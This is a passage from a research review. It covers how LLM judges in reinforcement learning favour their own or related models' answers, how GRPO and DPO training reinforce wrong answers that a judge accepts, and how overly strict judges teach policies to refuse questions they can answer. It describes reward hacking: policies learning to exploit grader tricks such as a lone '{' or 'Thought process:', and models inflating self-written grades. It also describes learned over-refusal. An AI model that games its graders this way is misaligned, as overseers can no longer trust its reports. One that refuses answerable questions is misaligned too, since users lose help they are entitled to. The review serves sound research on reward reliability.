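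$$\Delta = P(\text{picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{picks another model's wrong answer})$$

They applied this to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly wrong, they used answers that a panel of other models had judged worse. The table gives some of the results.

| Judge | Task | Cases | Probability of picking its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
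|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 20 | 54% | +20 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 50 | 62% | +19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 50 | 21% | −4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 58 | 65% | +23 |
| Gemma-2-27B | MMLU | 123 | 43% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 873 | 22% | +12 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 1,476 | 50% | 0 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 59 | 49% | −18 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that, on average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the control. The effect was no longer statistically significant in about half of the judge and task combinations. But judges vary widely, and for some large models a third or more of the original effect remains.

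The control overturns the earlier conclusion about size. The smallest Qwen model chose its own inferior answers half the time, the rate expected by chance, and chose another model's inferior answers just as often. On AlpacaEval, the excess in favour of a model's own inferior answers was about zero for Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, then rose to 5 points at 7 billion, 9 at 14 billion and 12 at 32 billion. The finding that stronger models favour their own inferior answers more therefore still holds, at least for Qwen, although much of the original effect disappears.

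The self-preference reported in early work holds up worst for news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 supplied the gold labels, so these figures depend on its judgments of quality, but they show no sign of self-preference.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict lowered harmful self-preference, and that judges trained for long reasoning had the lowest rates. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied the control, they found no consistent reduction, and the excess often grew for Qwen models. Both findings can be true, since reasoning may help a judge detect mistakes in general without removing the extra leniency towards its own.

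The control can use answers from any model that also got the question wrong, including the judge's relatives, so it may subtract some preference for relatives along with the effect of difficulty. To check whether the judge might merely be favouring its own conclusion, Roytburg and colleagues limited the replacements to answers that made the same mistake as the judge's. The results were similar but less precise.

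Wrong verdicts are still harmful, because a policy gets the same reward for a wrong answer whether the judge lacks the knowledge to reject it or favours text from a related model. But the cause affects the choice of remedy, since an unrelated judge with the same gaps in knowledge would make much the same mistake.

### Grading one answer at a time

Reward judges in reinforcement learning often see a single answer, but the figures above come from side-by-side comparisons. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested both formats in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decided whether answers met individual criteria that a program could check, such as "no commas" in the instruction-following test IFEval or passing a given unit test in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The bias was considerably larger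 when judges compared answers side by side than when they scored them separately.

The paper's main measure is the ratio of a judge's false-positive rate on its own outputs to its average false-positive rate on the outputs of models from other families. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On LiveCodeBench, the ratios were 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for the open model gpt-oss-120b, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen3 model.

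A ratio of 20 can reflect a small absolute difference when the judge rarely errs. It could mean 40% against 2% or 4% against 0.2%, and GPT-5 judged 97% of the LiveCodeBench criteria correctly. Strong programmers also leave subtler bugs. To account for difficulty, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges graded them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. For gpt-oss-120b, it fell to 1.1 in the hardest group and 2.0 in the next, and neither value was clearly different from 1. Difficulty seems to explain part of the effect for gpt-oss-120b but not most of it for GPT-5.

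The remaining effect for GPT-5 may be a shared blind spot more than a preference, because the ratio also reflects how hard it is for a model to find bugs it missed while writing.

The bias appears in the scores when the criteria are matters of opinion. Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with human-written criteria, and took the majority verdict of five large judges as the reference. After they adjusted for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 inflated its own score by 4.6 points out of 100 and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 by 10.9, while Llama 4 Maverick did not inflate its own.

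### Recognition and familiarity

Researchers have proposed two mechanisms for whatever preference remains. On the recognition account, the judge detects that a text is its own and scores it higher for that reason. On the familiarity account, the judge scores any text higher if it finds the text easy to predict, and its own text is usually the easiest. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. For an answer of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ it is

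$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge gives to each token. Lower values mean more predictable text.

Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the judge, and compared judges' choices with human choices in each group. Four of the six open models they tested favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did, and later tests with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models gave the same result. For most of the models, this preference was about equally strong whether or not one of the replies was the judge's own, which suggests that the judges were responding to predictability rather than authorship. However, the six models date from 2023, and Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model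 with the largest measured bias.

Later evidence is divided. Pombal and colleagues found that the bias correlated with judges' ability to recognise their own outputs and with output length, but less with perplexity. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that self-preference was no longer significant after controlling for quality and each judge's severity. But judges gave their own text an average score of 5.16 when it was correctly labelled as theirs and 4.60 when it was labelled as another model's. Familiarity cannot explain this difference, because the text was identical.

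The labelling result shows that a judge can respond to information about authorship, but not that it infers authorship when that information is missing. A reward judge's prompt normally doesn't name the writer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of that bias. The study interprets the rest as an affinity for the judge's own kind of output.

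Rewriting experiments also fail to settle whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it or because it is more predictable to them. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, which reduced the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4. Rewriting removes features a judge might use to recognise its own text, but it also makes the text less predictable to that judge, so both explanations predict the drop.

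An experiment to determine whether recognition or familiarity causes the preference would have to vary authorship and predictability independently while keeping quality fixed. It could include text by other models to which the judge assigns high probability, and text by the judge itself (sampled at a high temperature, for instance) to which it assigns low probability. If recognition is the cause, the judge should favour its own text whether or not that text is predictable, and show no preference for another model's predictable text. If familiarity is the cause, scores should rise with predictability regardless of which model wrote the text.

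If the judge recognised the policy's text as its own and added the same bonus to every numerical score, the bonus would cancel in GRPO, as general leniency does. With yes-or-no verdicts it might not cancel, since a bonus could get borderline wrong answers accepted. But if the judge favours predictable text, the bonus differs between answers in the same group, and training pushes the policy towards text to which the judge assigns the highest probability. The studies above compare texts by different writers, so they don't show how much the bonus would vary among one policy's answers.

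### Judges from the same family

A judge in reinforcement learning is more often a relative of the policy than an exact copy. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement of preference for relatives. The study used models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and 194 open-ended prompts. A judge from each family compared responses from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No judge assessed text it had written.

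An obvious way to measure a judge's family preference is to compare its support for its own family with its support for the others. Awuni and colleagues show that this mostly measures which family writes better. On that measure Qwen, the strongest writer, seemed to favour its family by 16 points, while Yi, the weakest, seemed to have no preference. They instead held the writer fixed and varied the judge. If $P(j,c)$ is the average support that judge family $j$ gives to writer family $c$, the preference of family $f$ is

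$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

The quality of the family's writing now appears in both terms and cancels. The crossed comparison of false-positive rates uses the same reasoning. On this measure, all four families favoured their own writing: Gemma by 8.4 points, Yi and Qwen by 7.6 each, and Llama by 3.4. The average was 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

The result held when Awuni and colleagues controlled for length, style similarity and a set of human labels, though the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items. Removing the Qwen judge reduced the effect to 3.7 points, so it depends more on one family than the average suggests. The judges also picked a different winner in 55% of comparisons when the order of the answers changed, and counting these cases as ties probably made any real preference look smaller.

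The same data partly support the familiarity account. Text from the judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for the judge, compared with about 4 for text from other families. Controlling for this predictability reduced the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but it remained significant. Awuni and colleagues warn against treating the 61% as the share of the effect that familiarity causes, because more predictable text may also be better in ways a judge should reward.

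Other studies disagree about which families show the effect. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used regression to estimate it and found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their relatives, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B underrated its own text. Pombal and colleagues found a family effect among Gemma models on HealthBench but none among Llama models. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), changing the annotator from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted measured personality traits in the directions expected from family preference, but the shifts were small on average and concentrated in particular traits.

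Several tests found little or no such favouritism. *BAITBENCH* (2026) estimated same-family effects of −0.82 and +2.51 percentage points, and both intervals included zero. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge preferred its own family's feedback 2.8 points less than the other judges did.

Another small test allows the crossed comparison with more recent models. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 scored explanations that systems built on each of several models had written. For the accuracy of the explanations, the GPT judge gave the GPT-based system 0.73 and the Gemini-based one 0.85, while the Gemini judge gave them 0.67 and 0.90. The same-family advantage is therefore

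$$\frac{0.73 + 0.90 - 0.85 - 0.67}{2} = 0.055$$

For the quality of the descriptions, the same calculation gives −0.015. With two judges and opposite signs, this is weak evidence either way.

Judges in some families probably favour their relatives by a few percentage points, while judges in others show no measurable preference, so a null result for one pair of families is weak evidence about another. These studies also define relatives by developer and name, so they don't measure how much larger the effect would be for two models fine-tuned from the same weights.

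### Relatedness through training data and base models

Models can become related through the text they learn from. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a judge favours models trained on synthetic data it generated. A policy from a different family might therefore still be related to its judge, if the judge wrote the policy's fine-tuning data. Goel and colleagues also found that, after controlling for accuracy, judges scored a model higher the more its answers resembled their own, so similar behaviour may matter more than belonging to the same family.

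Some evidence that judges favour related models comes from models that read images as well as text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour two later LLaVA models, which inherited much of its training procedure. Among four models built on Qwen, the judge showed a positive preference for the writer in 9 of the 12 pairings of different models.

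Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning data more directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations and had each judge its own answers against the other's. The DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had fine-tuned on different data. Similar fine-tuning apparently left fewer differences between the answers for the judges to favour. A weaker preference for its own answers would not protect a policy from the judge's errors, because a judge can treat two models evenly by being equally lenient to both.

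Reward models also tend to favour completions from the model they were built on, according to the appendix of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models. The preference can thus persist when a model that writes text is turned into one that only scores it. Writing style appears to have a modest effect on reward models in most cases. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), sensitivity to the style of particular models explained about 1% of the variance in rankings on average, but 4–16% for individual models.

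## How training makes a policy produce the wrong answers its judge accepts

### A group of eight answers

Suppose a policy in GRPO training writes eight answers to a question. Two are right, four give the same wrong answer, and the other two are wrong in different ways. The judge shares the policy's base model and accepts the common wrong answer as well as the right one. Six answers earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted answer has an advantage of $(1-0.75)/0.43 = +0.58$, and each rejected one has −1.73. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives +0.54.)

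Each copy of the mistake receives the same advantage as a right answer, but the group contains twice as many copies of the mistake as right answers, so the mistake gets twice as much total reinforcement. A judge that accepted only the two right answers would give each of them an advantage of +1.73 and each of the six wrong answers −0.58.

A simplified policy illustrates this effect. It has one adjustable score for each distinct answer and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Each answer's initial probability equals its share of the group, and one small update adds a tenth of the answer's total advantage to its score.

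| | Right answer | Shared mistake | Other two wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in the group | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total advantage, judge accepts the mistake | +1.15 | +2.31 | −3.46 |
| Total advantage, judge accepts only right answers | +3.46 | −2.31 | −1.15 |
| Probability before the update | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Probability after, judge accepts the mistake | 25% | 56% | 19% |
| Probability after, judge accepts only right answers | 36% | 40% | 24% |

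With the lenient judge, the share of accepted answers rises from 75% to 81% while accuracy stays at 25%. Someone watching only the reward would think the policy was improving. If training continues until all eight answers in a typical group are either right or the shared mistake, every reward is 1 and the judge provides no signal that could remove the mistake. A real network shares its weights among all answers, so its probabilities would not change this neatly, but the advantages would have the same signs.

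### Random errors and shared errors

The lenient judge in this example accepts four of six wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 67%, and rejects no right ones. Another judge could have the same error rates because it accepts wrong answers at random. For that case, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers under GRPO:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{1 - f - r}{\sigma}$$

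Here $f$ is the false-positive rate, $r$ is the share of right answers that the judge rejects, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $f + r < 1$, right answers become more likely relative to wrong ones, and the judge's errors only slow learning. With $f = 0.67$ and $r = 0$, the difference is about 0.77.

In the group of eight, the right answers have an advantage of +0.58 and the six wrong answers average −0.19, again a difference of 0.77. But when the judge's errors are random, every wrong answer has the same expected disadvantage, so over many groups they all become less likely. When the judge always accepts one particular mistake, that mistake is reinforced in every group and only the other wrong answers are discouraged. Two judges can therefore have the same error rate and average advantages, while only one of them trains the policy to produce a specific wrong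 answer.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found that random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors that a policy could learn to trigger led to plateaus or collapse. In one study they cite, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 test, compared with 75.9% without the flips. In another, Egashira and colleagues made the grader accept wrong answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean reward. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it.

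Some wrong answers, such as a wrong date, can win the judge's approval on only one question, unlike a magic word that works on every question. Zhu and colleagues ran the closest test of these question-specific errors in the review, replacing correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Accuracy did not collapse, perhaps because learning a wrong answer to one question has little effect on the next. A standard correction for noisy rewards failed on these labels even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. The correction assumes that the errors don't depend on which answer the policy gives, but here they did.

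Some methods use no judge and reward the answer that the policy gives most often. In the group of eight, this would give each copy of the mistake an advantage of +1 and each right answer −1. Gupta and Joshi describe a run of this kind in which the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

Larger groups do not reliably protect against judging errors, because errors within a group tend to occur together. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this for rule-based checkers on 24,998 groups of eight answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, so eight verdicts carried about as much information as $8/(1 + 7 \times 0.53) = 1.7$ independent ones. Differences in difficulty between questions may explain part of this correlation. We would also expect a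 high correlation for a judge that shares the policy's mistakes, because it makes the same error on every copy of a wrong answer.

### Why inaccurate policies are the most exposed

The judge-truth gap follows from the policy's accuracy and the judge's two error rates. If the policy is right with probability $a$, the judge accepts right answers at a rate of $a(1-r)$ and wrong ones at a rate of $(1-a)f$. Subtracting the accuracy from the sum gives

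$$\text{gap} = a(1-r) + (1-a)f - a = (1-a)f - ar$$

If a judge accepts 90% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, its acceptance rate exceeds the policy's accuracy by 71 points when that accuracy is 20%, by 42.5 points when it is 50%, and by 4.5 points when it is 90%. The judge's error rates are the same in all three cases, but a more accurate policy produces fewer wrong answers for it to accept. The share of accepted answers that are right also rises, from 21% at 20% accuracy to 90% at 90% accuracy, so training the least accurate policy mostly reinforces wrong answers.

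The gap can never exceed $1-a$, because a judge cannot accept more than 100% of the answers. No experiment could violate this bound, although Zhou (2026) calls it falsifiable in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Experiments can, however, measure how close training brings the gap to the bound.

### Scores that rose without any training, 2024

Two studies from 2024 found that judges' scores rose without a matching rise in quality, even though no weights changed. Both used self-refinement, in which a model writes a text, grades it, and revises it using its own feedback.

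In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays written by people. In each run, the same model acted as author and judge, revising the essay five times. Three human annotators per essay graded the results using the same written criteria as the judge. GPT-3.5's scores for its own revisions rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human ratings eventually rose as well.

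Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. For GPT-3.5, the gap between the judge's scores and human scores was clear when author and judge saw the same number of rounds and statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 with the same weights, which read one essay at a time, gave scores close to the human ones, so the shared conversation must have contributed a good deal to the gap. Pan and colleagues suspected that the two roles exploited the same shortcuts because they were the same model, but they did not test a judge built on a different model.

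Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, tested six models over ten rounds of self-refinement. In the translation task, each model marked the errors in its own translation, scored it from −25 to 0, revised it, and kept the revision only if its own score improved. A human annotator graded samples of Yoruba-to-English translations from the start and the end and found no measurable improvement. Self-bias, the model's score minus the true score, rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5.

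The same study tested the selection step of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method. Each model wrote several translations and selected the one it rated highest. Llama 2 7B's self-bias, measured against an automatic quality metric, rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

Part of this growth would occur with any noisy judge, even an impartial one. If 32 candidates are equally good and the judge's scores contain independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score will exceed the true quality by about two standard deviations. Keeping only the revisions that score higher has a similar effect over ten rounds. So the growth shows that selection favours answers the judge overrates, but not how much of the overrating occurs because the judge wrote the answers. Xu and colleagues explicitly left open whether a model is also biased towards models from its own family or with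 the same pretraining data.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou's experiment added weight updates and a correctness check that the judge had no access to. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K training set. The same model scored each answer between 0 and 1 without a reference answer, and scores of 0.5 or more counted as accepted. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question for DPO, and ran two such rounds with each of three seeds.

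Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by turning off the model's reasoning mode and asking for a short structured answer. On the 1,319 test questions, the untrained policy was right 21% of the time. The judge accepted 72% of the policy's answers before training and 94% afterwards, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was 74 points, close to its ceiling of 79.

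Most of that gap existed before training, when the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers and the gap was 51 points. Only about 28% of the answers it accepted were right, so many of the winning answers in the DPO pairs were probably wrong. That would explain why accuracy didn't rise even though the judge accepted nearly all the right answers.

The same model wrote and judged the answers, so the pass rate could have risen only because training made the judge more lenient. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) shows that this can happen. Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with reinforcement learning on grades that each model wrote for itself as part of its output. On a summarisation task, Llama's grades rose to about 0.95 while its measured quality stayed near 0.05, compared with a quality of about 0.20 when an external metric supplied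 the reward. A policy that writes its own grade can learn to write a high one even when it could recognise that the answer is bad, so grades can become inflated without a shared blind spot.

Zhou ruled out this explanation by having the original, frozen judge grade the trained policy's answers. On a subset of 128 test questions, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion one and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion one. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the policy had learned to write wrong answers that the unchanged judge was more likely to accept. Because the test questions were not in its training data, it must have learned something more general than particular wrong numbers. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before training and cleanly laid out, with errors in the arithmetic.

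In a DPO run that used the judge's verdicts as the reward, the judge's pass rate rose by 14 points while accuracy did not change. A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded exact matches with the correct answer. Its accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. The inflated pass rate therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

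The control used exact matching, which is unrelated to the policy but also free of the judge's errors, so it can't show whether it matters that the judge was the policy's own model. Isolating the effect of relatedness would require a third run with an unrelated judge whose false-positive and false-rejection rates on the policy's initial answers match those of the self-judge. If the gap grew more under the self-judge, the excess would be the effect of relatedness. Pan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues didn't make this comparison either. Zhou tested judges from other families, panels of judges, and judges that had to answer the question first, but didn't match their initial error rates to those of the self-judge. Zhou thinks the blind spot is a feature of reference-free judging in general. If so, an unrelated judge would offer little protection.

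Zhou's other settings show how much accuracy matters. The table gives results from runs in which each model judged its own answers.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap (points) | Gap after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 18% | 82 | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 | 74 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 | 62 |
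| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 42% | 58 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM-Plus (a variant of GSM8K), with chain of thought | 84% | 16 | 9 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (questions that invite misconceptions) | 89% | 11 | −4 |

With chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer), the gap shrank to 9 points because there were fewer wrong answers, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. This result also comes from a single seed. A benchmark's difficulty affects the gap only by changing the model's accuracy. On the two hardest levels of the MATH competition problems, Qwen3-4B with chain of thought was right 64% of the time, and the gap before training was 9 points, compared with 51 points on grade-school problems with reasoning suppressed.

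The replication with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge gave less uniform results. The model started with 24% accuracy and a 65% pass rate. In three of five seeds, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and the false-positive rate rose from 54% to 75–82%. In the other two seeds, neither rate rose. Outputs in the three inflated runs also became longer, and 40–44% hit the length limit, up from 14%. Qwen's accepted mistakes had become shorter, so training seems to have led the two models to different ways of passing their judges. The two unaffected runs show that a lenient judge and a low-accuracy policy don't guarantee inflation, at least within two rounds.

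### What the policy already writes

Training can reinforce only the answers that the policy samples. Zhou's best-of-16 experiment shows how much selecting from the policy's ordinary output can inflate the judge's pass rate. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems and judged them itself, with hidden unit tests as the gold label. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 points higher than the share of programs that passed the tests. When the judge picked the program it rated best of 16, the difference was 59 points (95% interval 51 to 67), while the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

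No weights changed, so the policy was already writing wrong programs that looked acceptable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites this result to support the view that such inflation comes from selection among answers the policy already produces. As with the translations, a judge with purely random errors would also produce a growing gap. If it had only a 20% chance of accepting each wrong program, it would accept at least one of 16 wrong programs 97% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the effect of selection than for a blind spot shared by the policy and the judge.

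Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested directly whether a policy's habits determine which of a judge's errors it learns to exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems and studied 14 tricks that some judges accept in place of an answer, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Their seven judges saw the correct answer, unlike Zhou's. Lyu and colleagues measured how often the starting policy produced each trick and how often the judge accepted it. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded uses per step, which they call exposure, is

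$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times P(\text{policy writes the trick}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

This is the same product of policy and judge probabilities that determines how fast training rewards wrong answers in general.

The base policy produced these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues added them to a short round of fine-tuning. They varied the doses so that a policy might often produce a trick that the judge rarely accepted, or rarely produce one that the judge often accepted. The policy learned to exploit at least one trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the trick it exploited first had the highest exposure, but that trick had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2.

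Exposure predicts which trick a policy exploits first, while the judge's acceptance rate has more influence on what the policy ends up writing. Both effects appeared in one of six later runs for which Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance. The starting policy wrote "{" in 2.5% of its answers and "Thought process:" in 0.7%, and the judge accepted them 69% and 86% of the time, so their exposures were 4.3 and 1.5 rewarded answers per step. The policy exploited "{" first, at step 40, despite its lower acceptance rate, but by step 300 "Thought process:" had replaced it. Under GRPO, an answer becomes more likely only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer in its group. Once "{" filled most of each group, that average was close to the acceptance rate for "{", and only a trick with a higher rate could still become more likely.

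A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. One judge graded the policy's ordinary answers with 98% balanced accuracy and another with 93%, but on hard problems the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three seeds and the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

Problem difficulty also affected whether the policy exploited its judge. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the policy. In seven pairs, the policy exploited a trick only on the hard problems, and no pair showed the reverse. The judges accepted the tricks equally often on both sets. But the exploitable judges accepted only 19–23% of all answers to hard problems, compared with 61–67% for easy ones, so an accepted trick had an advantage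 of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

Lyu and colleagues got these results with one small policy and planted tricks, and did not vary whether the judge and policy shared a base model. Ordinary mistakes occur without being planted, and in Zhou's main experiment 51% of the untrained policy's answers were both wrong and acceptable to the judge. By comparison, no trick in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues took hold when its exposure was below 0.75% of the answers. But the 51% covers hundreds of different errors, each tied to its own question, and training can spread them only to the extent that they share a feature the judge accepts.

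The judge's initial false-positive rate also predicts less about ordinary mistakes than it did about tricks. Zhou proposed ranking settings by risk by multiplying this rate by the share of wrong answers. Among the four Qwen3 sizes, the 8-billion-parameter model ranks lowest because its judge was the strictest at first. After training, however, its gap was larger than the 14-billion-parameter model's, and its frozen judge had the highest false-positive rate of the three for which Zhou reports the change. The initial rate was measured on the untrained policy's errors, which missed the errors that training later made common.

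## How a judge's mistaken rejections become refusals in the policy

A judge can also reject right answers. This seems less dangerous than accepting wrong ones, because a policy that gets no reward for a right answer usually just learns more slowly, as *TinyV* (2025) reported for rule-based checkers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in which the grader rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to solve the arithmetic problems in Chinese, OLMo3-7B learned to confuse the language detector, and both then got better at arithmetic. They argue that even a grader that rejected everything in one domain would only stall learning there, since the policy would get no useful signal.

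That argument assumes the policy has to answer. If it can earn some reward by declining, declining is better than giving a correct answer that the judge will reject.

### Paying a policy to say "I don't know"

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. Guessing therefore had a higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the guess. Across 814 runs, the graders included the dataset's answer key, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and five open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters that judged answers without seeing a reference answer. Each run normally used 120 steps of GRPO on 750 questions from TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open, and a penalty kept the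 policy close to the untrained model.

Suppose a policy answers "Rome" six times in a group of eight and says "I don't know" twice. If the judge accepts "Rome", each "Rome" has an advantage of +0.58 and each refusal has −1.73. If the judge rejects "Rome", the signs reverse and each refusal has an advantage of +1.73, regardless of how large the reward for refusing is. *KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) points out that refusals have a positive advantage in any group of refusals and rejected answers, as long as a refusal receives a higher reward than a rejected answer.

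Their own experiments show how strong this pressure can be even when the grader has the correct answers. They used a reward scheme from *TruthRL* (2025), which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. After training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 83% of the test questions from Natural Questions (a set of real search queries), and the share it answered correctly fell from 23% to 12%. A policy that refuses nearly everything may also be unable to recover. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) finds that the reward signal and the pull towards the original model vanish together in such a policy. In Yue and Vance's study, 31 of the 814 runs ended with the policy refusing at least 95% of new questions.

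A lenient judge has the opposite effect. Each judge reported the probability that an answer was correct. At the default threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted about half of Llama's wrong answers on PopQA. Llama learned to answer almost everything and gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when it was trained with the answer key. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds. In the strictest setting, each judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained policy's answers. For the Qwen judge grading Llama, an answer needed a probability above 0.98 to be accepted.

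A judge this strict must reject many right answers, even if every answer it accepts is right. If a share $\rho$ of all answers is right and the judge accepts a share $A$ of all answers, it rejects at least $1 - A/\rho$ of the right ones. Llama was right 83% of the time and the judge accepted 37% of its answers, so the judge had to reject at least 55% of the right ones. It rejected 56%. The number of right answers rejected was thus determined by the threshold, though the judge's own probabilities determined which ones it rejected.

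### Twelve training answers

Seventeen of the 750 PopQA training questions asked for the capital of a former state, and Llama answered twelve of them correctly. The strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of those twelve. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 0.96 probability of being correct, which was below the threshold.

Yue and Vance then tested the trained policies on capitals that had not appeared in training, those of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama could name 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training with the strict Qwen judge, it refused to name 98% of those 187 and 1% of the present-day capitals. It still named the capital of Kazakhstan but answered "I don't know" for the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. With strict judges built on Mistral, Gemma and OLMo models, Llama refused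 to name 89–94% of the 187. The Qwen policy refused to name 53–82% of the former-state capitals it could name before training, depending on the judge.

Part of this loss comes from strictness alone. When the answer key rejected right answers at random, often enough to produce the same overall refusal rate, Llama refused about 50% of the questions about known capitals of former states, and Qwen refused 19%. Both policies were already less reliable on former states, which may be why even random rejections affected these questions more.

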